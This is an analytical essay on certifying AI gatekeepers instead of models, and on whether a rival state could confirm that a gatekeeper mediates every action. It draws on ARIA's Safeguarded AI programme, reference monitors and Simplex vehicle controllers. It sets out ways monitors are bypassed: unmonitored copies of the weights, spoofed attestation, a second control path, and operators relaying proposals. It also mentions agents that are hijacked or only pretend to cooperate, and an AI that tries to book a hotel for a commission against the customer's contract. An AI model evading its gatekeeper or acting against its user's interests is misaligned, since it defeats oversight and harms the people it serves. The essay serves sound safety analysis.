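# Certifying an AI gatekeeper instead of the model, and whether a rival state could confirm the gatekeeper is in place

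## What a gatekeeper certificate says, and what a rival state would have to confirm

An AI gatekeeper is a program that stands between a powerful AI system (the *model*) and whatever that system could affect. The model proposes an action, and the gatekeeper lets it through only if it meets a stated safety condition. Several research efforts, including the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, aim to attach mathematical proofs to such programs. This approach is attractive because a gatekeeper can be short and conventional, and people have been proving things about programs like that for decades. It is much harder to prove how a model will behave, because training produces it as billions of numbers, called its *weights*.

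A certificate can therefore cover either the model or the gatekeeper. A proof about the model would establish that it never proposes anything dangerous, while a proof about the gatekeeper establishes that nothing dangerous gets past it. The gatekeeper proof doesn't show whether the model is well behaved, confused or hostile. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency's AI that tries to book a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The gatekeeper, which has no information about the commission, blocks the booking because the AI cannot prove that the hotel has the rating the customer's contract requires.

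Suppose one state (the *host state*) runs a model behind a certified gatekeeper and offers the certificate to a rival (the *inspecting state*) as reassurance. The certificate is a mathematical argument about a program. The inspecting state still has to find out whether that program sits between the model and the outside world on every path, for every copy of the model.

### What the proof establishes

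Suppose a model proposes settings for a national power grid every five minutes, specifying how much each generator should produce and which lines should carry the load. The proof about its gatekeeper needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. For the grid, this includes the equations for power flow and assumptions about how much demand can vary and how often a line fails. The proof also needs a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. For the grid, it might require that the chance of a cascading blackout stay below one in a thousand per year.

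Somebody then has to prove that the gatekeeper passes only settings that respect the specification, given the world model. The *proof certificate* records this proof in enough detail for a machine to check each step, and the *proof checker* is the small trusted program that does so. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the source of most of this vocabulary, puts the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of code. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it takes little computation, so nobody has to trust the finder, which may well be another AI.

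*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the gatekeeper's loop for AI agents that call software tools. The monitor intercepts each call before it executes, computes the state the system would reach, and either commits the call or discards it and returns the reason to the agent. On the grid, the gatekeeper would compute the power flows resulting from the proposed settings and reject the settings if those flows break the limit.

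Designs differ in whether the designers or the model must prove that actions are safe. In one kind, the gatekeeper applies a fixed rule, and its designers have to prove in advance that every action the rule permits is safe. This can be hard even when the danger is easy to define. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a car crash, which is much easier to define than the full set of situations in which braking leads to one. Their design therefore requires the model to supply a proof with each action, and the gatekeeper only checks it. The one-off certificate then states that the gatekeeper admits no action without a valid proof. For a rival state the difference is small, because in both designs the certificate describes the gatekeeper and nobody examines the model.

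Either way, too, the guarantee is conditional:

> If the world model holds, and every action passes the gatekeeper, then the probability of harm stays below the stated limit.

Critics have challenged the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers used a proof tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The result covered bugs in the onboard code, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Steve Omohundro, a long-standing advocate of provable safety, replied in the comments that engineers can design systems from the start so that proofs about them are possible, and that physics already provides good formal models.

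Dalrymple and colleagues allow for some error in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid with a new setting every five minutes goes through 105,120 steps in a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of error per step lowers the assurance to about 90 per cent. That allows a chance of failure of up to about 10 per cent, far more than one in a thousand. Even if both states accepted the world model and the specification despite this, which is a generous assumption, the inspecting state would still have most of its work to do.

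### The condition that the proof leaves alone

The remaining condition is that every action passes through the gatekeeper. The proof assumes this, but whether it holds depends on cables, credentials and staff in the host's buildings. A path around the gatekeeper is worse than an error in the world model, which weakens the guarantee by an amount one can at least try to estimate. The path removes the guarantee, because anyone who controls it can use it for exactly the actions the gatekeeper would refuse.

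*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a machine-checked theorem that holds for any AI agent, including one that an attacker has hijacked or one that only pretends to cooperate. The theorem assumes that a monitor sees every relevant effect before it happens. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not cover effects that bypass the monitor, and that the proof software confirms the derivation but does not validate the deployment.

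Their example shows how easily the assumption can fail. A security firm permits its agent to read web pages on a client's site but not to submit data to them. A monitor deep in the operating system can detect each connection the agent opens, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading or submitting, so the monitor could allow a forbidden request to a permitted address. To enforce the rule, the monitor has to be placed where it can read the unencrypted request. The proof is the same for both placements.

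*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a scheme for authorising high-risk AI actions, likewise assumes that actions cannot be executed by any other route, and lists this among its "deployment assumptions". Dalrymple and colleagues require approval of every output but do not commit to a method for containing the model.

Computer security has had a name for the missing part since the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different levels of clearance had to share. He proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for it:

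- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access goes through it, without exception;
- it is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system acted for it, mostly in a mode that suspended the check. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely.

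A gatekeeper certificate meets the smallness requirement more strongly than testing could, because a proof covers every case. It does not help meet the other two requirements, that nobody can alter the gatekeeper and that all traffic passes through it. A certified gatekeeper that someone has altered, or that half the traffic avoids, has the same weakness as the HIS 635.

### Why the host counts as an adversary

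A buyer of ordinary software can often accept that gap. The vendor may be careless, but it does not want the security check to fail, and it will usually fix a bypass once somebody reports it. Anderson complained that the designers of his time had assumed this kind of benign setting, in which violations were accidents, so their controls protected against little else.

A host state may want a bypass because it loses time, money or a military option whenever the gatekeeper refuses a request. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that even a developer who has agreed to a safety plan can have reasons to depart from it, since the plan may be expensive to follow and may rule out lucrative uses. They assume that the party trying to defeat an inspection is a well-resourced state, and for the top of the range they cite operations comparable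 to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike a vendor's accidental flaw, a bypass built by a state with those means would be placed where the state expects inspectors not to look.

Tests and site visits are less useful against deliberate cheating than against carelessness. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", hired experts who try to break into a system, because if a team finds no way in, the system's security is still unknown. Similarly, an inspector who finds no second cable bypassing the gatekeeper can't be sure there isn't one, especially since the host chose which rooms to open.

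Another, deeper mismatch is in who controls the computer. Anderson's concept assumes guarded premises, protected communications and hardware that works properly. To prevent hidden "trap doors" in the software, he recommended that cleared staff write it in a secure environment. That made sense because the Air Force owned the computer room and worried about a user at a terminal. Here the room, the guards, the cleared staff and the hardware all belong to the state whose word is in question.

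A certificate that would reassure a rival only if the host state were honest adds little to the host's own assurance. An honest host has as much reason as any other to want something better. None of this implies that host states generally cheat.

### Four claims

The inspecting state therefore has four things to confirm:

- *validity*: the proof about the gatekeeper is correct;
- *identity*: the program running in deployment is the one that the certificate describes;
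- *mediation*: every output of that running model passes through the gatekeeper;
- *coverage*: no other copy of the model runs without the gatekeeper.

Validity is the easiest of the four claims to confirm. The inspecting state can take copies of the certificate and the gatekeeper's code and run its own proof checker on its own computers, without visiting the host or using its equipment. The host gives up some secrecy, because the code shows exactly which actions the gatekeeper allows, but it can keep the model's weights private. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such proof certificates could help parties with little mutual trust to coordinate. They draw a comparison with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify that the other was not diverting its nuclear activities to military purposes. The comparison seems to weaken their argument, because nuclear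 inspectors check what happens in facilities, which corresponds to the other three claims, and a proof certificate contains no information about facilities.

The usual evidence that the running program is the certified one is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the two programs' fingerprints match, they are almost certainly the same program. However, proofs often concern the code people write, while computers run a translated version, and Anderson already warned that the translating software could itself contain a trap door. Some device also has to compute the fingerprint and report it truthfully. In *remote attestation*, a processor signs a statement about the program it has loaded, so the check depends on the processor and its signing key. That key is then the *root of trust*, which every later check relies on without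 verifying. If the host can extract the key, it can sign false statements about which program is running.

Mediation is harder because it requires showing that the model has no other way out. An engineer can seal the model in and leave a single exit. *Kairos* (2026) places the monitor where all input and output crosses an isolation layer, so it observes everything that leaves, including actions the agent never declared. An engineer can also make the controlled equipment reject commands that lack the gatekeeper's credentials, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does for cloud systems. Substations could likewise ignore any setting without the gatekeeper's signature.

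An inspecting state could trace the cables, read the network configuration and send a substation an unsigned command to see whether it is rejected. These checks provide real evidence, but only about the day of the visit. They are weaker against a host that keeps a spare copy of the signing key, or that has an operator read the model's proposals off a screen and type them in elsewhere. Credentials also protect only equipment that checks for them. The host's own substations may do so, but a computer in the inspecting state, which is presumably what that state is worried about, does not check for the gatekeeper's credentials.

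Coverage is by far the hardest to confirm, because a model's weights are just a file. A trillion one-byte weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them leaves no mark on the original. The model also runs without the gatekeeper, producing the same proposals whether or not another program inspects them afterwards. A copy on suitable chips therefore works immediately, and it may work better for the host, with no refusals and no waiting for proofs.

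The evidence for validity, identity and mediation concerns one installation, which the host can show to a visitor, while coverage concerns everywhere else. A host could run a declared site with every fingerprint matching and every cable accounted for, and also run a second copy of the AI in another city, without changing anything inspectors measured at the declared site. Omohundro is confident in proofs, but he grants in the same discussion that his long-run designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the risk to be highest before that infrastructure exists.

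Scher and Thiergart, who approach the problem from arms control, also require both knowledge and oversight of every running copy. They can suggest only indirect evidence: records of where the chips are, security strict enough to keep the weights inside a few monitored buildings, whistleblowers, and intelligence work. If consumer hardware can run the model, they think controlling all such hardware is likely infeasible.

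## The gatekeeper in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to try to build gatekeepers of this kind. Its first director, the Dalrymple of Dalrymple and colleagues, hoped that states would one day use the programme's tools to check each other's AI systems. Less than two years later, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work at the centre of the plan.

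### The design of 2024

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) criticises the way developers test models, which is to ask a finite set of questions and count the unsafe answers. One unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but finding none is as inconclusive as a failed break-in by one of Anderson's tiger teams. Users also build programs that call a released model repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any test can cover. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would be below a fixed limit for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones.

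The first version of his plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), already proposed a "gatekeeper" that checks proof certificates. The word's meaning varies in the programme's documents. Sometimes it means a whole production process, and in 2025 ARIA still defined it as "an AI system tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents". A gatekeeper in the narrower sense, a program that passes or blocks single actions, is only one of the things this process could produce.

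The process begins with the world model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would extract physical data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and propose equations that fit the data. Human experts would then audit the result, because every later step depends on it being correct. Dalrymple calls the audited world model a "root of trust" for the certification. For the power grid, a rival would first have to trust a description of the host's network that the host's AI had helped to write.

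The safety specification comes next. Dalrymple's example is a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone, compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In words:

> The probability that a person is injured with the AI in control must not exceed *p*, counting only the ways the unknown facts could turn out in which that person would have escaped injury had the AI done nothing.

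If a storm would have cut the power to a hospital anyway, nobody blames the controller for the consequences. But on a grid, "doing nothing" might mean leaving the last settings in place while demand drifts away from supply, which would soon cause blackouts too. The calculation would then exclude injuries in all those cases, so a fairly careless controller could stay within the limit. Two states could also agree on *p* but disagree about what counts as doing nothing.

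Additional frontier models then search for a proof that the system meets the specification. They write out a certificate, and a proof checker confirms it. Developers would prove the checker itself correct. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of the thesis, explains that the classic example of such a certificate is a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state of a system a number, rather like an amount of energy. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system must settle down. As with other certificates, checking such a formula takes much less work than finding it.

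Dalrymple was unsure that proofs would always be feasible, so he also allowed a weaker certificate, the record of a randomised calculation that estimates the probability of harm. A host that chose its own random numbers could repeat the calculation until it got a low estimate, so the numbers would have to match a public source of randomness that the checker can consult. This is one of the few places where the design protects against a dishonest host.

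Finally, a training process turns a frontier model into a controller for the task. If a proof attempt finds a case that breaks the specification, the trainers can add that case to the training data and try again. They also train a *backup policy*, a second controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. It takes over when verification of the main policy fails. On the grid, it might run expensive reserve generators and leave a wide margin on every line. A fallback is necessary because many systems can't safely be switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic.

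### Proving the network or checking its actions

Dalrymple's design allows for two kinds of verification failure. Either nobody manages to prove the main controller safe before deployment, or a check rejects one of its actions during operation. Short descriptions of the programme can easily confuse the two.

In *static verification*, the trainers produce a neural network that is easy to prove things about, and prove in advance that it respects the specification for every input the world model allows. The proof covers the network that acts on the world, so nobody needs to approve its individual actions.

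*Runtime verification* puts a fast version of the verifier into the running system, where it checks each action before it takes effect. The certificate then covers the combination of proposer, verifier and backup policy. The proposer can be any model, and only runtime verification leaves it unproven.

The main argument for runtime verification is that it requires less computation. A static proof has to cover every situation in advance, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of cases. Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. A runtime check only has to consider the grid's current state and where the proposed settings would lead. However, it has to finish by a deadline, and while five minutes is ample for a grid, a car would need an answer in a fraction of a second.

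The two methods also overlap. Dalrymple wanted runtime monitors even on statically proven networks, to detect when sensor readings depart from the world model. The runtime design still needs a static proof for the backup policy, because nothing checks the backup. That proof should be easier, since the backup can be much simpler than the model it replaces.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 according to the strength of the guarantee:

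- Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing.
- Level 6 is a random search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever.
- Level 7 adds a deliberate hunt for failures, guided by the system's internal states.
- Level 8 adds a known limit on how much the search has left uncovered after a finite time.
- Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including outright proof.
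- Level 10 is the same with a proof short enough for people to read.

They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Version 1.1 of the ARIA thesis aimed at levels 7 to 9, after Dalrymple widened the original plan to allow estimates that become correct only in the limit.

This scale measures how strong a guarantee is, regardless of when it is obtained, so static and runtime verification can each fall at several levels. A complete proof about a network is at level 9, and so is a runtime check that derives a sound bound for every action it allows. If the trainers can't find a static proof and rely on a long search for failures instead, the guarantee drops to level 7 or 8. A runtime guarantee may also drop to those levels if the verifier has to estimate probabilities under a time limit.

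The difference between level 7 and level 9 is large for a rival state. At level 9, the rival can rerun a proof checker on the certificate. Below level 9, it may have to repeat a long search, and if the internal states of the host's network guided that search, the rival needs the network to repeat it.

### What the host can keep secret

A static proof has a similar difficulty even at level 9, because it is a theorem about the particular mathematical function that the network's weights define. Dalrymple planned software that would let a training system "check in" a network and would then verify proofs about it. To confirm such a proof for itself, an inspecting state would need the weights too, or some cryptographic substitute for them, and with the weights it could also run the model.

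A runtime proof can apply to whatever action the model submits, so the rival can confirm the certificate without seeing the model's weights, and the host can upgrade the model without a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a guarantee about an AI's output is possible even if the AI is uninterpretable. This is the strongest argument for certifying the gatekeeper between rivals, since neither would hand over its most valuable model to reassure the other.

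The programme's security rules would also have made it hard to give a foreign inspector a copy of the network. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning group to work in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of weights and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas, because a successful method would also make AI easier to misuse.

Keeping the weights private still leaves a secret in the exchange, because a state can't judge the proof without the world model. A good world model of a national grid shows which lines would bring down the rest if they failed, and a hostile state should never have that information.

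Cryptography may help. ARIA funded a project called "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification" at the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre. Ammann points to *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and to confidential computing, but says adapting them to this problem needs further work. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof could show only that a controller is safe according to a hidden world model, and the rival could not tell whether that model describes the real grid.

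### What the proof does not identify

The runtime proof doesn't mention the model, which protects the weights but also means the proof fits any model. The certificate would be just as valid if the gatekeeper stood in front of a chess program, or if the host had never installed it. The list of theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes certificates as arguments that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The controller and the world model are both mathematical objects, so a proof about them can't show that the gatekeeper is running on a particular machine.

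Static verification makes it somewhat easier to confirm the network's identity, because the proof concerns one exact network. The host could publish a fingerprint of the weights, and an inspector could later compare it with the network in operation. Dalrymple also listed, as a stretch goal, software that would compile a verified network into a deployable package, with high assurance that the package computes exactly the function in the proof. This would guard against translation errors, but an inspector would still have to find out which program the host's machines were running.

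The methods also differ in coverage. A second copy of a statically proven network has the same proven behaviour wherever the world model holds, so an undeclared copy doing the same job is of little concern, whereas a second copy of a model that depends on a runtime gatekeeper has no guarantee. This advantage of static verification is limited because the trainers make the proven network by adapting a frontier model, and the unproven original still exists. The proof also applies to only one task, so a network with a proof for balancing a grid has none for anything else the host might use it for.

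So the runtime version is easier for the host to accept but gives inspectors more work, because they would have to verify by other means nearly everything that a static proof at least partly establishes.

### Why states were supposed to cooperate

Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling language and proof checker to be open-source, with no patents unless the holder pledged not to use them aggressively. He ultimately wanted them to become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which different actors could verify certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. The first steps were limited to joint workshops, research visits and some sharing of information. He aimed them particularly at countries whose citizens Britain exempts from security clearance for sensitive research, in practice mostly allies.

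His argument that rivals might eventually join rests on a game with two players, set out in an appendix. Each player chooses once between safe designs and mainstream AI development. An accident has a value of 0 for everyone, while winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident has a value of 1. Safe designs make an accident less likely but earn less at first. For *T* years they bring in only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would, and after that they catch up. With γ as the yearly discount factor, the fraction of the total value that safe designs retain is

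> α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)

Dalrymple uses a discount rate of 5.33 per cent. For a successful programme, he assumes that *T* is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent, which gives an α of about 0.66.

If both players choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning the race. A player who chooses mainstream AI against a rival with safe designs almost always wins. If the winner used a safe design, the loser still gets at least 99 per cent of the winner's value, because Dalrymple makes the generous assumption that rivals would develop safe designs as a multilateral project.

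Let *s* be the probability of an accident with safe designs and *m* the probability with mainstream ones. When both players choose safe designs, each can expect about α(1 − *s*). One who switches to mainstream AI while the other stays put can expect about 1 − *m*. Neither has a reason to switch as long as

> α(1 − s) > 1 − m

Dalrymple defends 50 per cent as the "least confident" estimate of the chance of an accident. If *m* is 50 per cent and α is 0.66, the condition holds when *s* is below about 24 per cent. The game is then a *stag hunt*, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, and to defect if the other defects.

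States act on what they believe, though, and Dalrymple expected those beliefs to lag behind reality. He thought that even after a successful programme, people might expect safe designs to need 13 years and to earn only 6 per cent in the meantime. That lowers α to about 0.54, so *s* must be below about 7 per cent.

The appendix does not model undetected cheating. It includes no strategy of promising safe designs while secretly running mainstream AI, no probability of detection, and no cost for inspections. One could reply that the equilibrium already covers secret cheating, because the players choose without seeing each other's move. A player would therefore gain no more from a secret switch than from an open one, and the inequality shows that switching brings no gain.

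This reply works only if both states accept the same numbers. Suppose one state has great faith in its engineers and puts its own risk of an accident with mainstream AI at 30 per cent. It then expects 0.70 from cheating and at most 0.66 from keeping its promise. Its rival can't observe that estimate and has good reason to worry about it.

Suspicion that a rival is secretly cheating can be enough to end cooperation. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is cheating, and suppose, for illustration, that the loser of a mainstream race keeps half the winner's value. With α at 0.66, *m* at 50 per cent and *s* at 10 per cent, a state does better to abandon safe designs once *q* exceeds about 43 per cent. If *s* is 20 per cent, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. The exact numbers matter less than the state's need for evidence about *q*. A valid certificate provides hardly any, because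 a cheating host can present the same certificate as an honest one.

### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase, for which it had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper process needed. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first stage was to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

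The director explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive by default. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and the money went to the open-source tools instead. His leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall is a kind of gatekeeper, but it filters network traffic and doesn't have to predict how a proposed action would affect the grid.

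ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems too, though it let the existing ones finish. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had announced nine teams working towards quantitative guarantees in safety-critical sectors. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a way of offering AI that would be much less risky than general-purpose chat access. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

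That explanation deserves more attention because it concerns coverage. A gatekeeper on one channel reduces overall danger only if people can't get the same capabilities through another. ARIA ran into this problem even though no rival state was trying to deceive it.

Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026, after Ammann had become director. Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely" and turns instead to "societal resilience", starting with software that can withstand AI-assisted attacks. A country can pursue this by itself, because proving its own firewall correct benefits it whether or not other countries do the same, and it doesn't need to inspect them. The combination of main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller remains in the new thesis as one of many possible applications.

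Ammann also states the identity problem more plainly than the earlier versions did. Someone who did not produce a verification needs "good reason to trust that the proof actually pertains to the system in question". Her examples are a regulator who receives a vendor's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. The parties in these examples usually share a legal system, so a vendor who passed off one product as another could end up in court, a risk that a host state does not face. She doesn't ask whether every output passes through the check, or how many copies of the system exist.

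The newest projects could help with mediation. ARIA is funding eight of them with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA says they range "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". A proof that a software container has only one exit would let an outsider check the method of containment, which is part of what Dalrymple and colleagues leave open. It would not rule out an operator copying proposals off a screen, and the host would still have to show that it uses the container.

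ARIA has so far described what these projects aim to do but said little about results. In its call for the cybersecurity work, it notes that an attacker needs only one workable series of exploits, whereas defenders have to protect every way in. An inspecting state has the same disadvantage, because it has to rule out every path around the gatekeeper while the host needs only one. In a further call, which opened in September 2026, ARIA asks teams to state their threat models and assumptions, and submits each verified system to a specialist group of attackers.

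ARIA has not reported any gatekeeper from the programme in daily use. One of the more advanced application teams, led by the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and begun working with industrial partners. The commercial product most similar to a gatekeeper may be one from Amazon's cloud business. *The Great Security Update*, a podcast episode with Kathleen Fisher and Amazon's Byron Cook, describes it as automated reasoning checks for AI agents and policy compliance. Checking an agent against a written policy seems much closer to enforcing the travel agency's hotel contract than to limiting the probability of injury on a power grid.

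## Safety monitors around untrusted flight and vehicle controllers

Control engineers were putting unproven controllers behind a safety check, with a backup controller, more than twenty years before ARIA planned to do the same for AI. Lui Sha set out this design, called the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Vehicles are about the easiest case for a gatekeeper, because textbook physics supplies the world model and a few wires carry every important command. An inspecting state should therefore be able to confirm that commands pass through the gatekeeper in a vehicle, if it can do so in any system.

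### A backup that takes over

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An *advanced controller* drives or flies the vehicle well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A *baseline controller* is a simple backup proven to keep the vehicle within a safe region. The *decision module*, the gatekeeper in this design, monitors the vehicle's state and hands control to the backup when the advanced controller could soon cause a safety violation. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running before they applied it to neural networks.

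Suppose a vehicle moves at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its gatekeeper checks a new command every 0.1 seconds. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate. If the gatekeeper looked only at the vehicle's next position, it would allow this with the obstacle 3 metres away, since the vehicle covers just 2.01 metres in the step. But the vehicle would then be moving at 20.2 m/s and would need another 20.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 40.8 metres to stop. The gatekeeper may therefore allow acceleration only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

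> 2.01 m + 40.8 m ≈ 42.8 m

The vehicle needs at least 42.0 metres to hold its speed for one more step. Between 42.0 and 42.8 metres, the gatekeeper can block acceleration but let the vehicle hold its speed. Below 42.0 metres, the vehicle has to brake.

The backup here is the brake, and one line of algebra proves that it works. For other systems with linear equations and linear limits, engineers can compute both the backup and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. Aircraft are not linear, and no direct method exists for them. The classic design also has a practical drawback. After a switch, the backup stays in control forever, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out.

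### Checking the backup as well

Classic Simplex, like ARIA's design, needs a proof about the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues check the backup at run time too, so neither controller needs a proof.

The decision module always stores a plan, which is a list of commands that it has already found to be *permanently safe*. If the vehicle executes these commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, it will never enter a forbidden state under any disturbance the world model allows. A car's plan might end with the car stopped at the side of the road. Fast aircraft can't stop, so their plan might end with each one flying in its own circle until a human intervenes.

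Each step of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to reach safety.
3. The decision module tests whether the plan is permanently safe. If it is, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the old plan stays.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the vehicle and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.
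5. The vehicle moves to a new state, which depends on the command and on any disturbance.

In the braking example, the new plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill and stay there. With the obstacle 50 metres away, this plan passes the check and the vehicle accelerates. At 42.5 metres it fails, and the vehicle starts to brake under the stored plan. The advanced controller regains control as soon as it proposes something that passes. If a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and uses the stored plan, so a slow computer may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily but does not make it unsafe.

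The safety theorem, in words:

> If the system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans, then the system never enters a forbidden state, whatever the two controllers output.

The proof is a short induction. After the vehicle executes the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The decision module replaces the remaining plan only with another permanently safe plan.

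The second premise is that the world model, a description of how the vehicle moves, is accurate. The decision module can only test a plan against this description. Mehmood and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because traditional control theory also needs an accurate description. The first sentence of the proof contains a further premise, that every executed command comes from the decision module. This is true by definition in the theorem, but on a real vehicle it depends on the wiring.

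A decision module that rejected every plan would satisfy the safety theorem, but the car would stay parked. A second theorem therefore covers *transparency*. It guarantees that the advanced controller stays in charge throughout if that controller never proposes a command from which there is no safe way out, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Transparency matters to an inspecting state as well as to the host, because a gatekeeper that often refuses harmless commands gives the host a reason to build a way around it.

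### Robots and F-16s

In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations of the design, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used an optimisation method that does not guarantee a good answer, and the researchers could make them unsafe by stopping it early. The decision module overruled the advanced controller 10 times. All 12 robots arrived, and they stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

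The other experiment used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The aircraft began evenly spaced around a circle, all flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second, and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup was a set of neural networks that researchers had made by compressing a collision-avoidance table, with some loss of accuracy. Most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft at a time.

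| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but made the aircraft swerve much further than necessary. With 15, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These results support the theorem's most appealing claim, that two faulty controllers can make a safe system. They are less conclusive about whether the predictions can be computed fast enough. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and an aircraft needs nearly a minute to reach the centre of the largest circle. Predicting a minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take one such processor about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new manoeuvre every two seconds.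 With a processor for each aircraft, it would take just over a second. Prediction was much faster for the robots. Even with sensor errors or disturbances in the world model, computing where seven of them could end up took about two milliseconds.

### Weak brakes and a second wire

The guarantee for the 20 m/s vehicle can fail in two ways. In the first, the proof is correct but the world model is wrong. Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², because they are worn or the road is wet, while the gatekeeper still assumes 5 m/s². Stopping from 20.2 m/s then takes 51.0 metres instead of 40.8, so the vehicle must be about 53 metres from the obstacle to accelerate safely. The gatekeeper allows it to accelerate at 42.8 metres. Even if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can from the next step onwards, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

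Engineers can build the weaker brakes into the world model and accept more refusals. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor that can also trigger the switch to the backup, so the system can cope with some physical failures. The monitor has to trigger the switch early, because a vehicle with weak brakes can't stop in time from 42.8 metres away, whichever controller is in charge. The distance measurement could also be wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception, the software that detects obstacles.

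An inspecting state could check the brakes itself, without the host's source code. A few hard stops on a test track, timed with a stopwatch, would show whether 5 m/s² is a realistic deceleration.

Now suppose the brakes do deliver 5 m/s², but another computer is also wired to the throttle, and the motor responds to its commands. With the obstacle 42 metres away, the gatekeeper blocks acceleration. The other computer accelerates anyway, and the vehicle hits the obstacle after 1.9 seconds at nearly 24 m/s. The world model is right, and its equations predict this crash for a vehicle that keeps accelerating, but the guarantee is void because the executed command didn't come from the decision module.

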